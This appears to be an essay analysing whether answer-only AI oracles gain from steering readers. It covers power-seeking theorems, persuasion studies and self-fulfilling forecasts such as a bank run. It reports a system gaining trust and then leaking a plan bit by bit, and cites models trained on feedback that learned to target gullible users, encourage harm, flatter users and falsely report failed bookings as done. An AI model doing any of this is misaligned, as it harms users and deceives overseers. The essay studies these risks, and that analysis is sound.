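According to a discussion on LessWrong, even a system that only says yes or no could spell out any finite plan, because the plan can be written as ones and zeros and the system can answer questions such as "Is the first bit 1?" In one version of the argument, the system answers correctly until people trust it, then uses its answers to convey a plan that serves its own goal.

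One objection is that readers choose the questions, and they don't normally ask for a plan one bit at a time. Suppose an engineer asks twenty yes-or-no questions about a bridge. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible series of answers, but the engineer won't string the answers together and run them as a program. They may lead to only three outcomes: the bridge stays open, is repaired or closes.

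A commenter, spenser n, replied with the example of a user who wants a program to help take over the world and asks for it one bit at a time until it is complete. The commenter admitted that the example was contrived, but concluded that restricting answers to yes or no adds no real safety.

Limiting each answer to one bit does at least slow the user down. A one-kilobyte program has 8,192 bits, which would take about 23 hours at ten seconds per question. The example shows that a restricted system could still help somebody with a harmful goal, if it can write such a program. It doesn't show that the system's own reward function would make harmful answers optimal, because the user supplied the goal. The developers also face the same difficulty scoring individual answers as with the two oracles, because nobody can tell whether a single bit of an unfinished program is right.

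The possible answers to an ordinary question can also lead to very different numbers of outcomes. Suppose a manager asks whether a proposal is worth investigating. If the system says no, the manager drops it. If it says yes, the manager asks four more yes-or-no questions, and each of the 16 possible series of answers leads to a different decision. If the system's utility depends on the final decision, at least 16/17 of every orbit weakly favours answering yes to the first question, whether or not the proposal is any good. If the system is instead scored on whether each answer is correct, and the manager's later decisions don't affect the score, this reason for saying yes disappears.

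## Do human readers supply the symmetry the theorems need?

The counts so far assume that a reader always reacts the same way to the same conversation. Real readers sometimes ignore advice they would usually take, so an answer leads to a given outcome only with some probability. The theorems allow for chance, but the probabilities on one side of the symmetry must exactly match those on the other, and there is little reason to expect people to be that regular.

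### What has to match

A copy has to match the lotteries, meaning the probabilities of each outcome, but not the strings that produce them. Suppose one answer is a single word that leads to outcome X for certain, and another is a ten-page plan that leads to outcome Y for certain. Swapping X and Y turns the first lottery into the second, however different the two outcomes are.

If readers are predictable and utility depends on the whole history, matches are always available. Each series of answers leads to one history with probability 1, and swapping two histories turns one certainty into another. If keeping the reader makes five histories possible and losing the reader makes two others possible, the five contain two copies of the two. At least two-thirds of every orbit then weakly favours keeping the reader, whatever the histories contain. (With discounted rewards on states, the timing has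 to match too, which is why the farewell message mattered in the account example.)

The symmetry is much harder to find when outcomes depend on chance, because swapping two outcomes exchanges their probabilities without changing the numbers, so the probabilities have to match exactly. Turner and colleagues expect matches to come from regularities in the environment. If a robot can reach three similar rooms, for example, whatever it can do in one has a counterpart in the others. A reader with no opinion about two brands of fertiliser might provide a similar regularity. If recommending the first brand makes this reader buy it with probability 0.8, recommending the second presumably makes them buy that one with the same probability. The match fails if the reader already prefers the first brand. Exact matches are therefore most plausible for choices that readers don't care about.

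A designer could also create a match on purpose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that going there is at least as good as staying out under most reward functions. The same would be true of an adviser if closing the reader's account led to Dreamland.

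Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept the conclusion, but then the danger is easy to remove. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, but then counting those states is a poor guide to what it would do. The second reply seems right to me for most goals a developer would set, and it applies to readers as well. A formal match is informative only if the system's goal could plausibly treat the matched outcomes differently.

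### A reader who usually follows advice

Take an adviser that can either lose its reader or keep the reader and give one more answer. Losing the reader leads to outcome 3 for certain. If the reader stays, the adviser has two answers to choose from:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the reader | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the reader, first answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep the reader, second answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

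Swapping outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble, so neither side contains a copy of the other, and the theorems don't apply. We can still count the reward functions directly.

Suppose the three outcomes have independent uniform rewards. The chance that outcome 3 is worth less than the better of the two gambles equals the value of that gamble, so the share that favours keeping the reader is the gamble's average value. Each gamble is worth 1/2 on average. The better one exceeds the mean of the two by half the gap between them, and the gap is 0.7 times the difference between the rewards of outcomes 1 and 2. Two uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average, so the share is

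1/2 + 0.7/6 = 37/60,

or about 62 per cent. If the reader always did what the adviser wanted, it would be 67 per cent. If the answers made no difference to the reader, it would be 50 per cent.

However, the majority does not hold in every orbit. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0. Losing the reader is best in the two assignments where outcome 3 gets 1. It is also best in the two where outcome 3 gets 0.95, because the better gamble is then worth at most 0.9. Keeping the reader is best only in the two where outcome 3 gets 0.

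How an orbit splits depends on where the middle reward lies between the lowest and the highest. If it is less than 80 per cent of the way up, four of the six assignments favour keeping the reader and two favour losing the reader. Between 80 and 90 per cent the assignments split evenly, and above 90 per cent four of the six favour losing the reader. When the rewards are drawn uniformly, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. So 80 per cent of the orbits favour keeping the reader, 10 per cent are even, and 10 per cent favour losing the reader.

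If the reader is more reliable, so that each of the two outcomes follows 98 times out of 100 when the adviser aims for it, there is still no copy and the theorems still don't apply. But only 2 per cent of the orbits now favour losing the reader, and the overall share for keeping the reader is 66 per cent. A small mismatch removes the guarantee for every orbit but hardly changes the average.

Larger mismatches matter more when there are many outcomes. Suppose the reader can end up with any of k outcomes. With probability q the reader does whatever the adviser wants, and otherwise picks one of the k outcomes at random. Against a single certain outcome, the share that favours keeping the reader is

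1/2 + q(k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

| Probability of doing what the adviser wants (q) | 2 outcomes | 9 outcomes | 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 70% | 74.5% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 54% | 54.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With perfect steering, the share approaches 100 per cent as the number of outcomes grows, as in the scaling law, but if steering is imperfect the share cannot exceed (1 + q)/2. If the adviser's steering succeeds only one time in ten (q = 0.1), the share is still only 55 per cent with a million possible outcomes.

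### Matches made by tossing a coin

Turner and Tadepalli's scaling law requires exact swaps too, and most of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad lists build on the original model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a different model, in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and only the final outcome has a utility. The agent can also choose at random between strategies, which allows some matches that would otherwise fail.

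For example, suppose losing the reader now leads to outcome 3 or outcome 4 with equal probability, while the two answers to a reader who stays work as before. Neither answer alone gives even odds of outcomes 1 and 2, but an adviser can produce even odds by giving the first answer with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7. Swapping outcome 1 with 3 and outcome 2 with 4 then turns the gamble that follows losing the reader into one that is available when the reader stays.

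The paper proves that if such a match exists, an agent with randomly generated utilities is at least as likely to choose the side that contains it as the other. "Randomly generated" means that the probability distribution over utility functions favours no outcome over another. In this example, with independent uniform utilities, about 66 per cent of utility functions favour keeping the reader.

The adviser never has to toss a coin, because a mixture of two answers is never worth more than the better of them. The mixture is needed only to complete the match in the proof. Mixing doesn't help in the original example, where losing the reader led to a certain outcome, because no mixture of the two gambles has a certain outcome.

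Having extra lotteries beyond the match doesn't always help either. Suppose a reader can prune a tree, spray it or leave it alone:

| Adviser's choice | Prune | Spray | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long reply, then one follow-up | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Long reply, then another follow-up | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Swapping pruning and spraying turns the short reply's lottery into the first of the long reply's two lotteries, which leaves the long reply with one extra. But both of its lotteries beat the short reply exactly when spraying is worth more than pruning, which is true in half of the assignments, so the extra lottery doesn't change the count. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also shows that a larger set of this kind need not be strictly more likely to win.

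### When the reader decides anyway

In the coin example, losing the reader led to outcomes the adviser couldn't produce any other way. But often the same outcomes are possible whether the reader stays or leaves. A reader who leaves the conversation still has the apple tree, and will still either prune it or spray it.

Suppose a reader without advice is equally likely to prune a tree or leave it unpruned. The adviser can raise the probability of pruning to 0.9 with one answer or lower it to 0.2 with another. If utility depends only on what happens to the tree, keeping the reader is strictly better than losing them for every utility function that values one result more than the other. This conclusion requires no symmetry, so the two answers don't have to shift the probability by equal amounts.

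*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves a general version. If an agent can improve on a lottery in every direction, then any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer to have those options. The paper applies this to survival. When an agent is destroyed, events continue without it, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. An adviser that loses its reader is in much the same position as a destroyed agent.

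The value of keeping the reader now depends on how precisely the adviser can steer. If the adviser could only move the probability of pruning from 50 per cent to 51 or 49, every utility function that depends on whether the tree is pruned would still favour keeping the reader. But the gain would be only a hundredth of the difference in value between the two results, so a slight disadvantage could outweigh it. According to the paper, real choices rarely or never satisfy its condition exactly, because each option usually rules something out. For instance, another exchange with the adviser might delay the pruning by a month.

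The result also depends on whether the utility function can distinguish a tree pruned after the reader left from one pruned on the adviser's advice. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), calls a decision "small world" if the same outcome could follow from two different choices, and "grand world" if each outcome could follow from only one. The grand-world version of the tree example has four outcomes, and the share of utility functions that favour keeping the reader falls from 100 per cent to the 66 per cent calculated above.

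Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions, because an agent may care about how a result comes about. A system asked to calculate digits of pi, for instance, might prefer not to interrupt its work to gather resources. For an adviser that maximises a score set by its developers, the scoring rule determines which version applies. If the developers score only the tree, the small-world version applies, but they then have to inspect the trees of readers who have left. If they can't, the rule scores all departures the same, and losing the reader again leads to a single certain outcome.

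### A preference for predictable results

Gallow's paper also finds that chance affects which choices are likely to be optimal. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and asks whether rationality alone makes some of Sia's choices more likely than others. But if the value of each outcome is independent and has the same symmetric distribution, then for any two single acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, however certain or uncertain its results.

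With three or more acts to choose from, those that leave less to chance are more likely to have the highest expected value. A gamble's expected value is an average, and averages tend to be moderate, so it is less likely to be the highest of several. The proof assumes that the values of outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution and that no outcome can follow from two different acts.

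Suppose an adviser has three possible answers. One leads to a certain outcome, and the other two each lead to a 50-50 gamble over a separate pair of outcomes. With independent uniform rewards, the certain outcome is best in 23/60 of cases (38 per cent), and each gamble is best in about 31 per cent. With normally distributed rewards, as in the proof, the figures are about 37 and 32 per cent. The certain outcome is also the worst of the three more often than either gamble, because its value is more often very high or very low.

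Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and an even gamble between two outcomes scores about 0.71. In the example of the reader who usually follows advice, the two answers score about 0.91 and 0.82.

For an answer-only system, this bias can favour either keeping readers or losing them. It favours losing them if readers who stay react erratically and readers who leave do not. Among answers that keep the reader, it favours those that leave less to the reader's discretion. Gallow makes a similar point about human extinction. A plan to get rid of people could depend on how they respond, which may be very hard to predict, even if a world without them would be more predictable.

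Gallow finds a second bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's prize, with the same choice each day for many days. Sia will probably wait, because the first prize is unlikely to be the best. An adviser is in a similar position if it can give further answers to a reader who stays. In the first worked example, either gamble alone would beat the certain outcome half the time, and having both to choose from raises the share to 62 per cent.

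A bias towards further choices can work against survival, however. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. All else equal, if Sia chooses a complete plan in advance, it is more likely to play in the first round than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin by playing. An adviser could likewise prefer a provocative answer, which might drive the reader away, over a safe one that settles everything.

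These biases make some choices more likely than others without making them likely overall. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision between n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best. With three possible answers, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being best, whatever the readers do.

### Reactions that can't be undone

In the first worked example, the reader's reaction was final, but many real reactions aren't. A reader who ignores advice today may come back next week, and the adviser can then try again.

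Proposition 5.5 in Turner and colleagues' paper limits how much a reversible change can matter. It covers two states that the agent can move between in one step, in both directions and with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ).

An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and then do everything it could have done by starting there, so it loses at most one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

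If winning a reader back takes n answers, the same reasoning gives a limit of (c − b)(1 − γⁿ), which is still below 0.1 for ten answers at γ = 0.99. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, but a failure loses only a step, the limit is about 0.02 at the same γ. The result is different if a failed attempt can drive the reader away for good. In the account example with four plans, closing the account left the adviser with a POWER of 1/2 instead of 4/5, and making the adviser more far-sighted did not narrow that gap.

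For a far-sighted system, permanent reactions therefore affect POWER most. A reader may leave for good, or a council may sign a contract that it can't cancel. Authority works similarly. Suppose a manager tells her staff to follow the adviser's purchasing recommendations without checking with her. Having this instruction in place at any given moment adds little to the adviser's POWER if she would readily renew it after withdrawing it, but it can add a great deal if she would never give it again.

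Repeated attempts can also restore a missing match. Suppose the adviser's two answers succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a reader who doesn't follow the advice comes back and asks again. An adviser that keeps giving the same answer will eventually get the corresponding outcome with probability 1. Under long-run average reward, the adviser can then reach three outcomes with certainty, one by losing the reader and two by keeping the reader. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 no longer matters, and at least two-thirds of every orbit weakly favours keeping the reader.

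Unequal odds therefore matter most where a reader's reaction has a permanent result. Turner and colleagues think that forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Theorem 6.13 applies to such a fork if one set contains a copy of the other. But if a reader's single decision determines which permanent outcome follows, the odds of that decision must still match for the theorem to apply.

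### How far text moves people

We need experiments to find out how much control a system's answers give it over its readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

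Compared with the control group, randomly recruited members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 points, and a group of 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for their research, and could win large bonuses. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters.

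In a second experiment, debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching achieved 9.7 points, 4.1 less than the AI. The researchers also tested an AI limited to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words, whereas the unrestricted AI in the first experiment had averaged 294. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that longer and faster answers give a system more influence over readers, but that limiting length and speed would leave most of its influence in place.

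These effects are large for a short conversation, but they fall far short of the control assumed in the simplest examples. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. So even with the AI, more than half of the opponents still did not support the position.

An average shift on a rating scale also doesn't give the probability of each outcome after each possible answer, which the theorems require. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from 13 people in 100 moving from 0 to 100 while nobody else moves. In a vote, the first pattern might change very few decisions, while the second would change 13 in 100.

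As a rough illustration, suppose an answer could shift the probability of a yes-or-no decision by 13 points in either direction from an even split, giving odds of 63 to 37 or 37 to 63. Against a single certain outcome, about 54 per cent of reward functions would favour keeping the reader. If the reader would otherwise decide the same question unaided, at even odds, and utility depends only on the decision, every utility function that values yes and no differently would favour keeping the reader. The benefit would be 13 per cent of the difference in value between yes and no. For that benefit, the adviser could rationally accept a risk of up to about one in five that the worse result becomes certain.

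The assumption of an equal shift in either direction goes beyond the data. The persuaders argued for one fixed position on each issue, so the experiment did not measure how far the same system could have moved the same people away from it. An adviser that can push readers only one way has far fewer outcomes to choose from. Under the small-world assumption, it would gain from keeping the reader only if its goal happened to lie in that direction.

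The results also differed between people. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among those whose initial agreement was low (25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose agreement was high (75th percentile). Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed had less room to move. Whatever the cause, such differences make it unlikely that one reader's reactions will exactly match another's. The AI's lead was statistically significant on all ten issues but ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much more consistent than its size, and the theorems require the sizes to match.

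Changing somebody's opinion may also be easier than getting them to act. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to the charity Save the Children. That shows text alone can lead people to give money. But this comparison doesn't by itself show how likely a particular person is to donate, or what other actions the same system could have led people to take.

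A single conversation doesn't show what a system could achieve with repeated attempts. If each conversation had an independent 13 per cent chance of bringing about a decision, ten conversations would have a 75 per cent chance. But people may become more resistant after the first refusal, or stop reading. To estimate the lotteries in the theorems, researchers would have to give a system several different targets with comparable readers, let the readers leave when they liked, and record what those who left did next.

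## Can a system gain by steering its readers where no theorem applies?

When readers are too irregular for the theorems to apply, we can still work out which answer scores highest under the specific score a system's developers chose. Under some ordinary scores, including accuracy, the highest-scoring answer changes what readers do.

### A forecast that empties a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. For simplicity, suppose the system can announce only 10 per cent or 99 per cent. If it announces 10 per cent, most customers stay calm, and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, customers hurry to the bank, and the chance really is 99 per cent.

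The newspaper uses the logarithmic scoring rule. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and anything worse is negative.

| Announced chance of a run | Score if there is a run | Score if there is no run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.056 |

Both announcements are accurate, but the one that predicts a bank run has the higher expected score because it leaves less uncertainty about what will happen. A system that maximises this score therefore makes that announcement, which causes the run.

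The system needs only one answer to do this, chosen from two, and it looks no further ahead than the scoring of that answer. Counting reward functions wouldn't have predicted the result. If rewards depended only on whether the run happened, each announcement would be best for half of the possible reward assignments. But the newspaper's score also depends on the announcement, and it favours the run.

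The score rewards certainty, which need not mean disaster. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 1 per cent and 90 per cent, the same system would announce 1 per cent and the bank would probably survive. Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. But an answer-only system can bring about a world only through what its readers do, and they conjecture that people will usually refuse to make a forecast come true if it is bad for them. They allow for exceptions, such as people selling shares because they expect the market to fall. A bank run is another exception, because each customer who expects a run does best to withdraw, although the customers as a group would be better off if nobody did.

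### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, meaning no report has a higher expected score than an honest one, as long as the report doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, and most work on scoring rules has assumed it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops the condition for yes-or-no questions and shows that proper rules can then reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

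Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied any finite number of outcomes. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. In their own version of the bank run, announcing a probability p makes the actual probability

p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

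so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would come true. If the system may announce any number, however, none of these earns the best logarithmic score. The best announcement is about 97 per cent, which makes the actual probability about 94 per cent. Its expected score is −0.252, compared with −0.325 for an honest 10 or 90 per cent and −0.673 for an honest 60 per cent. Exaggerating pays because it makes the run more likely, and the gain in predictability is worth more than the small error costs.

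A system can score higher by exaggerating even if only one forecast would match the actual probability once announced. Suppose that each ten-point rise in the announced probability raises the actual probability by two points, and that the two match only at 70 per cent. Under the quadratic score, another standard proper rule, the highest-scoring announcement is about 77 per cent, which makes the actual probability about 71 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and optimal.

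To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 cases with five outcomes, in which the actual probabilities depended on the forecast in a randomly chosen linear way. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, where the greatest possible distance is about 1.41. These were toy cases, so the figure is only a first indication of how far off a real forecaster might be.

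A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For two outcomes, if we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event, some rule keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as we like. But such a rule has to penalise errors at some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors at others, which makes it impractical. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves this. Even the two-outcome rule scores some fixed points higher than others, so it could still favour the run.

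Another approach is to repeatedly adjust the forecast to the probabilities that the previous forecast produced. In the bank formula, the forecast settles at 10 per cent if it starts below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it starts above 60. The system no longer selects a bank run for its score, but a bad starting point may still lead to one.

Rubi and Johannes suggest that ordinary training on past events might also produce an honest forecaster. When a forecaster's answers can't affect the events, reporting its estimates and maximising its expected score lead to the same answers, so the training data don't distinguish between the two. Honest reporting takes less calculation, which might make it easier to learn. Even if they are right, this doesn't change which announcement has the highest expected score.

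### Tracing a path through the reader

A more general way to look for such incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram. It has one node for the system's decision, one for its utility (here, its score), and others for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system that already decides optimally has this incentive on a variable if its expected utility could change were the variable to respond as if the system had decided differently, while the actual decision stayed the same. In the first bank example, the system announces 99 per cent. If customers behaved as though it had announced 10 per cent, its expected score would fall from −0.056 to −4.146, so the system has an instrumental control incentive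 on its readers' behaviour.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for at least some choice of the numbers behind the diagram. For an answer-only system, we can apply this test to different ways of scoring an answer:

| What determines the score | Is there a path through the reader? |
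|---|---|
| A reference answer fixed in advance | No |
| A rating the reader gives after reading | Yes, through the reader's impression |
| Whether a published forecast comes true | Yes, through what readers do |
| Whether a forecast comes true that nobody has read | No |

The last row is the idea behind Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. After somebody submits a question, the operators toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and give the system a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, they leave the answer unread until the event is over, and then give a reward of 1 or −1 for accuracy. The answer affects the world only on heads and the reward only on tails, so neither case contains a complete path.

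In practice, the path from answers to the events used for scoring can reappear. Rubi and Johannes point out that operators who don't get to read an answer may rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer can then influence the event used to score the first. If two companies each have such an oracle, each oracle has to predict what will happen when people read the other's forecast. The two could converge on a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have made alone.

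The path test doesn't require symmetry, a large number of outcomes or a far-sighted system, so we can use it where the theorems don't apply. Its conclusion is weaker, though, because the diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. A forecast that barely influences its readers has the same diagram as one that causes a bank run.

The test also doesn't separate harmful influence from useful influence. If developers score an adviser by whether the reader's apple tree recovers, the path from advice to score runs through the reader's pruning, which the advice is meant to influence. Sometimes a designer can remove only the unwanted path. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click, so it could gain clicks by changing users' opinions. If the reward instead depends on how many clicks a separate model predicts from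 users' original preferences, changing their opinions no longer helps.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

When a chat service trains its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, readers' reactions become part of the model's score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, then trained it towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones.

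The experiment covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different opening situations and only one or two answers per conversation:

- In therapy-style conversations, users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone rated the model well if it encouraged them. The model learned to do so.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
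- Users with political questions received strong agreement, even with extreme views.
- In the fourth setting, the model tried to book tickets with a software tool that failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

Three of the models are answer-only, but the booking model isn't, because software carried out its requests. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

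In these main experiments, all users gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then varied the therapy setting by making only a small share of users exploitable, describing them in their background information as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this share was 2 per cent, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the other 98 per cent properly. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have lost approval from most users and encouraging no one would have missed the approval of the few.

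This also made the problem harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, often showed little change after training. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores matched those of the original model. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model replaced its lies with a subtler tactic, trying to talk users out of the trip.

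Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues call the setting with undecided users unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback, since 2 per cent was enough in the simulation. The experiment does show that training can teach a system to gain reward by influencing its reader when that is possible, even in conversations with a single answer.

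### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case involved real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

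The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

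Readers' reactions also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences between answers, and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

This was a real product whose score partly depended on its readers' approval, and it became more agreeable. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI's account also doesn't describe anything like the selective targeting in the simulations.

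Later studies make the role of ratings more plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating others. After brief conversations with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted the model more. If readers prefer such answers, the answers will score higher when scores depend on readers' approval. *Position* (2026), which argues for models optimised for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure when preference labels reward affirmation.

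Sycophancy can also arise from training that does not aim at approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief. An agreeable answer is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a system has been optimised for its readers' reactions.

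### Steering without seeking power

One can accept all this and still deny that steering is power-seeking. The bank forecaster has nothing left to choose after its one answer, so both announcements lead to the same POWER. The therapy-style model also gave a single answer per conversation, and its training didn't reward it for a later chance to influence the same user. Steering can even reduce a system's options, for example if the newspaper stops using a forecaster whose forecasts cause bank runs.

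This objection seems correct to me. A forecaster scored on one answer may have a reason to cause a bank run, but that score gives it no reason to resist being switched off afterwards or to keep its readers. Rubi and Johannes also say that a short-sighted oracle would manipulate people only to make its present answer come true. But the bank's customers would still lose their money, so an answer-only system can be unsafe even if it doesn't seek power.

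Steering could still increase a system's influence as a side effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a user who keeps returning to an agreeable chatbot to talk about a personal conflict, revealing more each time. The chatbot could then use those details to influence the user more precisely. According to the paper, this is a possible mechanism to test, and the studies it cites don't establish the complete loop.

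This extra influence is worth seeking only if the system's score also covers later answers, as it does in some multi-turn training. One example is ofer's salesperson chatbot, which is rewarded for long-run payments. Another, from Rubi and Johannes, is an oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It could gain by giving a less accurate answer now if that led people to ask it many easy questions in quick succession. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. But the training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

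## Do the results carry over from optimal policies to trained models?

An optimal policy gives the best possible answer in every situation, and no language model does that. Turner and colleagues treated optimal policies as a reasonable formal model of highly intelligent agents, and left extending the theory to learned policies for later work. A trained model's output also depends on its training data, chance variation in training and the wording of its prompt, and the first theorems include none of these.

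### Choices that new settings can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect its choices to other outcomes. The parameters can be a reward function but don't have to be. In one example, a number from 1 to 6 determines how a game of Pac-Man ends, and the player dies only if the number is 1. This procedure doesn't maximise anything, but swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so five of the six settings keep the player alive.

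For the general definition, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about something in A when its parameters are θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B through n swaps if:

1. whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, each of the swaps gives a setting that makes B more likely than A;
2. every setting obtained this way is one that the procedure could have;
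3. different swaps never lead to the same setting.

Each setting that favours A then has n settings of its own that favour B. So in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This is the same scaling law, but it doesn't assume an optimal policy.

Suppose the three-turn adviser, whose score depends only on whether the reader's final reply is silence, "pruned" or "sprayed", makes many mistakes. It brings about each reply with a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the reply's reward. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of silence, which means losing the reader, is 51 per cent when silence has the highest reward, 31 per cent when it has the middle one and 19 per cent when it has the lowest. The adviser is therefore more likely to keep the reader than to lose them in four of the six possible assignments of rewards, the same number as for an adviser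 that never makes a mistake.

The result doesn't cover a procedure that leads to death whatever its parameters are, because such a procedure is not retargetable. A lack of skill can also keep a procedure from being retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. According to Turner and Tadepalli, an older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for keys and swords will make it leave. If a better algorithm can reach the sword but still stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards will make it leave.

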